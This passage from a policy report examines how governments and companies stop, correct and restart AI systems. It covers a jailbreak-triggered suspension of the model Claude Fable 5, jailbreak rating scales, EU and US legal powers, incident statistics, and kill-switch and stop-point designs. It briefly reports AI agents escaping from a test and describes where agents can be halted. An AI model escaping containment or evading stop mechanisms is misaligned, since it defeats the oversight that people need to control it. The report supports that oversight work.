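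The first question makes the result depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would probably also be rated CJS-0, because other models could do the same things. The company helped write a scale on which its own case would score near the bottom. It is still sound to consider what other models can do, because withdrawing one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from several others. But someone other than the developer should check the comparison, because the whole score can depend on it.

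The scale for rating jailbreaks was still a proposal in late 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the usual scale for software vulnerabilities. Its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of use, much like those in Anthropic's draft. Even an agreed scale would only describe how serious a jailbreak is, so governments would still have to decide which level justifies a suspension and what evidence should end the suspension.

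Consistent treatment also requires comparable tests of different companies' models. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI reported such a test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Because the test came after Anthropic had added its new classifier, it does not show whether the June suspension was justified. But it shows that a government that considers only the bypasses it happens to hear about may suspend one of the better-protected models.

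Reports of a bypass also need to reach the company that can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a bypass once they know of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for such weaknesses. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for bypasses of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

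### What European authorities can order

The EU AI Act contains written powers of the kind Anthropic had asked for. Articles 79 to 83 give national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, powers over AI systems. Article 93 gives the European Commission separate powers over general-purpose models.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority that finds a system in breach of the Act must require the company responsible to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Article 80 covers systems that their providers have classified as not high-risk. Under Article 81, if the Commission finds that one member state's measure against a non-compliant system is justified, every other member state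 must restrict the system too.

Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. Article 83 covers formal failings, such as missing technical documents. If these persist, an authority can restrict or recall the system.

Suppose that in 2028 the insurer's assistant misprices health cover in breach of the Act. The authority could give the software firm 15 working days to act. If the assistant priced 200 applications a day, up to 3,000 applicants could receive a wrong quote before the deadline, unless the insurer suspended the assistant sooner.

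Under Article 93, the Commission could ask the provider of a model such as Fable 5 to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a request, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would have less effect on an open-weight model, because downloaded copies would keep running.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Perez described them in detail two months later but gave no example of their use. National authorities have little to enforce so far because most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, but the Commission can already act on a general-purpose model.

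It may be hard to assign an agent to one authority. If the shop's refund agent became dangerous, a national authority might be responsible for the agent and the Commission's AI Office for the model inside it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division could delay intervention, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need. An authority without that expertise could still order a withdrawal, but it would have to rely heavily on the provider to judge whether the system was ready to return.

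### Seven binding instruments out of forty

The EU's rules on stopping AI are more detailed than most. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies written to govern AI and found a binding requirement to stop in only seven.

| Instrument | Who can order or must carry out the stop | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities, the Commission, and companies themselves | A breach of the Act or a risk |
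| Vietnam's Law on AI | State agencies, developers and providers | A serious incident |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A breach found by an investigation |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators, and providers for illegal content | Illegal content, a refusal to correct, or serious circumstances |
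| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Regulators and providers | A major security threat or a refusal to correct |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider, by revoking a customer's licence | The customer disables the labelling of AI-made content |

Only the EU, Vietnamese and first South Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it runs. The other laws provide for stopping a service or a customer's use of it. The EU requires a "stop" button on high-risk systems, but it gives the button to the people overseeing the system, and no public authority may press it.

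None of the forty instruments fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve or when operation may resume. According to Perez, none identifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. A provider could therefore have its model withdrawn under a clear legal power and not know what would allow the model to return to service.

The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. It therefore does not count California's restriction on Waymo's freeway service, which lasts until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. Regulators in such fields may have more complete rules for stopping AI than the survey suggests.

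### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned

Aviation regulators have long experience deciding when a stopped system may run again. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, and Europe followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded it on 13 March, before investigators had established the cause, but let aircraft already in the air finish their flights.

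The FAA's emergency order did not set a date for the aircraft to return to service. On 18 November 2020, the agency lifted the order and issued a public directive that specified the corrections each aircraft needed "before further flight". The return also required new pilot training and a new design review. Perez describes a similar sequence for the Boeing 787 in 2013, when airlines had to modify its battery system by an approved method before flying it again.

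| | Boeing 737 MAX | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped it | The FAA | The Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Aviation law, cited in the order | Not published |
| What had to change | Corrections listed in a public directive | No published list |
| Who checked the correction | The FAA | Anthropic and CAISI |
| Time out of service | 20 months | 19 days |

737 MAX crashes had killed hundreds of people, while Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass, so the much shorter suspension in Anthropic's case is not in itself a sign of carelessness. A more useful difference is that any airline could read what its aircraft needed to return to service, and outside engineers could argue about whether it was enough, while Anthropic's customers could only wait for an announcement.

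A condition for an AI model's return would have to differ from an aircraft directive, because no developer can yet rule out every bypass, whereas Boeing could change its software so that one faulty sensor no longer had the same effect. The government could have required the classifier to block a stated share of attempts, over a stated number of trials, without exceeding a certain rate of false alarms. For example, blocking all of 300 attempts would have ruled out a failure rate above about 1% for the reported technique, with 95% confidence. The government could have published such a condition without publishing the bypass.

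### The proposals in Congress

None of the main proposals in Congress had become law by early December 2026. Three of them would create a regulator for advanced AI within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers.

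| Proposal | What the government could do | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act | Place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | A discussion draft, with most measures starting only after 18 months |
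| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a running model slowed, suspended or shut down | No conditions for resuming |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. According to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

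The proposed House bill would allow an emergency shutdown order only after an incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the qualifying incidents as loss of control of a model, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A developer that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill would probably not have authorised the suspension of Fable 5, because nobody had lost control of the model and Anthropic knew of no damage. A government worried about a newly found bypass would still have to use another power or wait for harm.

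A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The developer could also take the case to a federal appeals court. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and doesn't say what a developer must do to restart a model.

### Could governments misuse these powers?

A government with the power to stop AI models could use it against a company it dislikes, or to help that company's competitors. The Fable 5 directive is not proof of such a motive, but its secrecy made one hard to rule out. If the government had published its reasons, outside researchers could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models and judged whether the order was proportionate.

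Perez proposes that each emergency order identify the activity to stop, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows that the order is still necessary. The order would also state the conditions for resuming the activity and who may certify that the company has met them. These safeguards would still let the government act quickly, because it could issue the first order on preliminary evidence.

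Court review may not be enough to protect a company from an unjustified withdrawal order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company with a single product could also go out of business before it won its case.

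Critics also worry that such powers would favour large firms. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had described a November plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The plan included a government power to block risky training.

This objection is stronger against approval before release than against emergency stops. If approval took three months, a large developer could keep selling its older models, while a start-up whose only model was awaiting approval would have no income. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt most small companies, since it covers only those with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model trained with a large amount of computing power. That threshold would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so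 a law that protects competition this way needs another way to stop such a model.

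## What does AI lack that the car regime has, and would it transfer?

Orders like the one against Claude Fable 5 are rare. Somebody stopped the AI system while it was doing harm in only a minority of recorded cases, and researchers have found even fewer in which somebody corrected it.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his method and excluded another 187 because AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

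In 972 of these incidents (80%), nothing interrupted the system. In the other 241, something did.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's or other private body's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or infrastructure provider | 34 |
| A technical mechanism built into the system | 32 |

Microsoft's decision to take its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, belongs in the first row. California's 2021 suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars belongs in the second.

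Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology existed and nobody had the legal authority to require its use (506 cases), or somebody would first have had to build the technology (126 cases).

The pattern reversed for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Among these, 5 cases lacked legal authority and 30 lacked technology. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the reversal is weak evidence about agents like the shop's.

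Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding independently. They agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and by his own judgement. He also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. Two models can clearly make the same mistake, though the overall error rate is probably lower than one in five because he deliberately picked hard cases.

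The finding about missing legal authority also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to take them down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

Perez did not count later patches as stops, so a case without a stop may still have been corrected. For example, he classed Grok's posts about South Africa in May 2025 as an incident without a stop, although xAI reversed the change to the chatbot's instructions within about a day.

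### How often does anyone correct one?

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) looked at what followed 1,060 incidents in another public collection, the AIAAIC repository. An AI system's design or development was changed after 112 incidents (10.57%), and companies made the changes in 109 of these. LinkedIn, for example, revised a name-prediction algorithm to reduce its gender bias. Content was removed or a product recalled after 121 incidents, and a product or feature was discontinued after 47. The most common response was a public statement by the party responsible, which followed 541 incidents.

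The figure of 112 is only a rough guide. An AI model coded the actions, and in a sample its labels matched those of human coders 87% of the time. If it erred equally often on every kind of action, it would have made about 138 mistakes about design changes, more than the number of changes it found. The count also depends on how the categories are defined. Xiao and colleagues counted Tesla's recall of about 50,000 cars, in which it discontinued an "Assertive" driving mode, as a removal and not as a design change. News reports also miss unannounced repairs, such as a sentence about receipts that the software firm might add to the claims assistant's prompt.

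Mumtaz and colleagues checked their 480 incidents against nine duties from the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary NIST framework. In 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the continuous monitoring that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. The monitoring duty was not yet in force, so this is evidence of poor practice rather than lawbreaking.

Mumtaz and colleagues also found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of incidents, almost three times Perez's share of stops. The two results are compatible because Perez required an interruption, whereas Mumtaz and colleagues searched the reports for keywords, so a withdrawal after the harm was over could count. Mumtaz and colleagues also left out scams, impersonation and other malicious misuse.

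The researchers also found that companies had at least partly met the monitoring duty in 87.5% of the cases they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those detected by outsiders. This result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used how an incident came to light as one sign of whether the company had monitored its system, which made a large gap almost inevitable.

None of these researchers measured how many corrections worked.

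### Who holds each step?

| Step | Type-approved car | US robotaxi | Hosted model | Agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn of the fault | Carmaker and owners | Operator and outsiders | Customers, then the provider | Deployer | Users |
| 2. Decide to act | Carmaker | Operator, or NHTSA by order | Provider | Each firm for its own part | Each holder of a copy |
| 3. Build the change | Carmaker or its supplier | Operator | Provider | Whichever firm controls the faulty part | Developer, or any capable user |
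| 4. Approve it | Carmaker, plus the authority if approved features change | Operator | Provider | Each firm for its own part | Whoever publishes the new version |
| 5. Sign it | Carmaker, sometimes with a supplier | Operator | Nobody, as customers receive no file | Each publisher, if it signs at all | Developer, for its own files only |
| 6. Deliver it to every copy | Carmaker, with owners' cooperation | Operator | Provider or cloud platform | Vendor for its own service, users for installed parts | Nobody |
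| 7. Verify that it worked | Carmaker | Operator, with a possible NHTSA query | Provider and customers, each in part | Vendor and deployer together | Each user |
| 8. Allow return to service | Carmaker, after any new approval | Operator, or the state after a suspension | Provider, or the government after an order | Deployer | Each user |

The robotaxi operator and the provider of a hosted model control most of the same steps, but the robotaxi operator faces broader outside supervision. NHTSA can investigate an ordinary driving fault, while a model provider faces comparable scrutiny only for certain uses and severe risks.

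Several firms handle the agent's steps, and a law could make one of them responsible for coordinating the others. But a law can't connect the developer of an open-weight model to copies on other people's computers.

### One company for the whole product

A carmaker is responsible for the whole car, even if a supplier wrote the brake software. The owner can report a fault to one company without having to work out which control unit caused it. The shop with the refund agent has no single company responsible for the whole system.

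The agent's vendor would be the natural choice, since it selected the model, wrote the prompt and installed the connector. It could have a duty to accept reports about any part of the agent, find the cause, and correct, replace or disable the faulty part. If the shop had assembled the agent itself, it would have the duty instead.

The vendor could bear responsibility for the whole agent even though it cannot repair somebody else's model. A carmaker is in the same position when a supplier delivers a control unit without its source code. It must still find a remedy, which gives it a reason to secure the supplier's help in advance. The vendor also has remedies that don't change the model, such as the check on refund amounts.

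### Can approval keep up with changing models?

A car's RXSWIN links its software to an approval, but the customer of a hosted model may have only the model's name. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can replace the model behind a stable name without breaking any promise. The paper is about robots that keep learning after they enter service, for which even a hash of the weights is out of date as soon as the weights change.

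Their solution is to tie the robot's identity to its permissions:

1. The operator writes a contract that lists what the robot is for, what it may do and who may update it.
2. A hash of this contract becomes the robot's public identifier.
3. A separate program checks the effect of every action the robot proposes and blocks any that the contract does not allow.
4. The robot may learn new skills within these limits. A new permission, or a new supplier for its model, requires the operator's signature and changes the identifier.

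Two robots could have the same identifier but different software, as two cars with the same RXSWIN could. Qin and colleagues built a research system that demonstrates many of these ideas, and they acknowledge that its protection fails if the checking program misjudges an action.

The claims assistant would need only a simple version of this. If it priced health cover, one number could identify the approved combination of model version, system prompt and connected tools. The software firm would keep the register showing what the number covered, and the insurer could check that it was running the approved combination. The model provider would have to tell the firm whenever it replaced the model, or the number would soon stop matching the system in use.

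Regulation 156 requires approval only for car updates that affect approved features. A similar limit for AI would matter because the best objection to approval is that AI products change too often. Anthropic corrected three faults in Claude Code in the two weeks to 20 April 2026. If each correction had taken three months to approve, users would have waited until July.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) mentions two further ways to reduce the burden. Under a change control plan, the authority approves a limited range of modifications in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. Under behaviour-triggered re-accreditation, a system needs a new assessment if it starts to behave differently in use.

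The two would work well together. A plan for the health-cover assistant might let the software firm reword the prompt if the new version passes a fixed set of 1,000 test applications, but require approval for a new model. If a reworded prompt passed the test and then mispriced real applications, the change in behaviour would automatically trigger a fresh assessment, which Regulation 156 does not provide for.

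This approach suits a system with a defined job. A general chatbot has no short list of approved features to compare an update against, so prior approval would make sense only for a few severe dangers.

### What suppliers would have to promise

Carmakers and their suppliers can agree in advance who will fix a security flaw. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but Perez notes that it doesn't specify what duties they have to one another when the system has to stop. None of the laws he surveyed requires the firms behind an agent to cooperate in stopping it.

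Firms sometimes cooperate voluntarily. After the Conficker computer worm began to spread in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would therefore require, before deployment, a plan that binds every firm whose help would be needed to stop the system.

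The same plan could cover corrections. For the refund agent, the model provider might promise to confirm within one working day whether the model had changed. The payment firm would promise to provide a list of recent refunds, and the vendor would promise to warn its other customers.

A large model provider cannot negotiate separately with every small vendor, and a small vendor has little power to insist on good terms. Standard terms set by a regulator would solve much of this problem. Volunteers are a harder case, because many would stop publishing free tools if doing so created legal duties. The vendor should take on the duty for any free connector it chooses, since it can read and change the code if the connector is open source.

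### Who should hear about a fault first?

Perez proposes that a deployer report a serious incident to the provider and the authority at the same time. The AI Act requires the deployer to tell the provider first, although the provider has financial and reputational reasons to keep its system running.

He would also give deployers the provider's test records for the system. If a deployer then supplied credible evidence that a system should stop operating, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. The Act already lets the public complain to the authority, but the authority only has to take the complaints into account.

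Car regulators already work with uncertain reports. NHTSA opened its investigation into Waymo and school buses with a single incident on file. Authorities would also receive many reports about AI systems before anyone knew whether the system was at fault, and providers could object to this. But sending the authority a copy would not delay the provider's own work, and similar reports from several deployers could reveal a common fault that none of them would recognise alone.

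This works only if the reports are comparable. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), no globally accepted standard defines an AI incident or specifies how to report one. One insurer might describe the receipt fault as an AI error and another as a complaint about claims handling, and the authority might never connect them. A standard form that recorded the model's version and the type of input would make the connection much easier.

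### Would public reports help attackers?

AI incident laws make much less public than American recall law does. California and New York keep individual reports out of their public records and require only annual public summaries. The EU rules don't provide for publication. Vietnam's national portal receives incident reports, but Perez notes that it publishes information about systems, assessments and penalties, not the reports.

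A public remedy report for AI could state the affected versions, the number of customers, the date of the first warning and the change meant to remove the fault. Unlike the American recall form, it should also give the number and type of test cases and how many the corrected system failed.

Such reports could help attackers if they described a security flaw before users had installed the correction. The danger is greatest for downloaded models and tools, because some users never update. But an authority could delay a report until the correction was available, as Aim Security did when it published its findings on EchoLeak only after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. It could also leave out the method of attack for longer if many copies remained vulnerable. Neither precaution would be necessary for the receipt fault, because no attacker can use it to break into anything.

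A more serious worry is that companies and employees would report less if everything became public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how American aviation encourages openness by letting people report safety problems confidentially, through a system NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. An AI regime could likewise keep near misses and employees' warnings confidential, but require a company that had corrected a harmful fault to publish a remedy report.

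### Who checks the correction later, and against what standard?

NHTSA's query into Waymo's school-bus remedy began almost a year after the update. AI regulators have no routine procedure of this kind. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act expressly tells authorities to take measures such as a recall only after serious incidents with high-risk systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act lets the European Commission decide whether to intervene.

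A follow-up check on a corrected AI system could be fairly cheap. Six months after the correction, the authority could ask several deployers for 300 recent cases like those in which the system failed, and run them through the current version. The provider would not have seen these cases, so it could not have trained the model on them. The delay would also help show whether later training had brought the fault back.

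Someone has to decide what counts as a failure. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that safety procedures in fields such as aviation and medical devices mostly deal with physically bounded systems that fail in recognisable ways. AI systems are spread across data, working routines and human judgement. A wrong refund, a biased job score and dangerous medical advice have little in common, so a single defect standard for all AI would be either too vague to enforce or too strict for harmless uses.

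American car law does not list defects in detail. The duty to correct them covers both a loose steering wheel and software that drives past stopped school buses, because both affect safety. AI law could likewise set a common procedure for notice, remedy and reporting, and let different regulators define the harms. An insurance regulator could treat repeated rejection of valid claims as a defect, and a medical regulator could set limits on dangerous advice.

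*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed work that draws on models from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, and found that researchers tend to recommend adapting them to AI in this way. The weakness of this approach is that a general chatbot may cause harm in a field that no regulator supervises. A general consumer authority would have to cover such cases, probably with less expertise.

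### A duty to keep the means to stop

Some current proposals concern the ability to stop a system more than the ability to repair it. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent, each of which may be under different control:

| Place | Who typically controls it | What may continue after a stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already given |
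| The agent's access to tools | Deployer | Attempts through another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | A new copy started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and its pending commands |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Work on processors already in use |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems |

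He would require whoever controls each place to maintain the means to stop the agent there and to use them when an authority orders it. His incident data support such a duty for vehicles and robots, where the technology to stop them was usually missing.

The AI Kill Switch Act would impose part of this duty on the largest developers, including a requirement to be able to suspend one pattern of use without shutting down the whole system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the bill covers companies with a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. It would not apply to the vendor of the shop's refund agent.

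Frazier objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026). Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that the switch itself would lead to disaster (*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, Washington Examiner, 2026). An attacker who gained control of it could halt a model that thousands of hospitals and banks were using, and an official could do the same by mistake.

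Some technical proposals would increase this risk. Researchers have suggested processors that stop working unless their manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews permission. This would prevent an operator from ignoring a stop order, but a failure in the renewal system could stop many services that had no fault.

A hosted model already has a single point of failure, because its provider can switch it off for everyone. Anthropic did so with Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. The switch would exist even without a legal duty, so it is more useful to ask how to control it.

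Perez would require the system to check that a stop command is genuine and that the sender has authority to give that particular command. The agent would have no part in the check and no way to disable it. Signature thresholds like Uptane's could add a further safeguard, for example by requiring one authorised signature to suspend an account but two, from separate organisations, to shut down a whole model.

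Customers also need to be able to manage without the system. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Perez would legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service during an interruption.

He also suggests delaying some irreversible actions so that a person has time to intervene. If the shop had held every refund for 24 hours, it could have cancelled the last day's 60 refunds on Thursday morning, saving $5,400. But every customer would have waited an extra day, including those who were owed exactly what the agent paid.

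### What has to happen before a system returns?

If an authority publishes the conditions for an AI system's return to service, as the FAA did for the 737 MAX, it can publish the required result but keep the test cases secret until the test is over. This prevents the developer from training the system to pass the test.

An agent needs a further condition because of its memory. An earlier version of a car's steering software has no record of what the faulty version did, but an agent may have copied a mistaken belief into its notes, passed it to other agents and acted on it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* proposes that operators should be able to trace a correction through all these copies, then restore a reliable starting point without erasing everything useful the agent has learned. Before the refund agent returned to service, the vendor would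 have to show that no stored note still recommended leaving the refund amount blank.

The car regime offers little help to people an AI system has already wronged. A recall repairs the vehicle, but anyone the defect injured has to seek compensation separately. An AI system may have made thousands of wrong decisions that remain in an organisation's records after the system is gone.

Frimpong describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In 2021, after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

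Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing an AI system. The organisation preserves the records of the system's decisions, reviews what went wrong, lets people challenge the results and makes someone responsible for the remaining harm. These steps also make sense for a system that will return to use. The home insurer should not restart its assistant until it has listed the customers whose photographed receipts the assistant rejected and put a named person in charge of reopening their claims.
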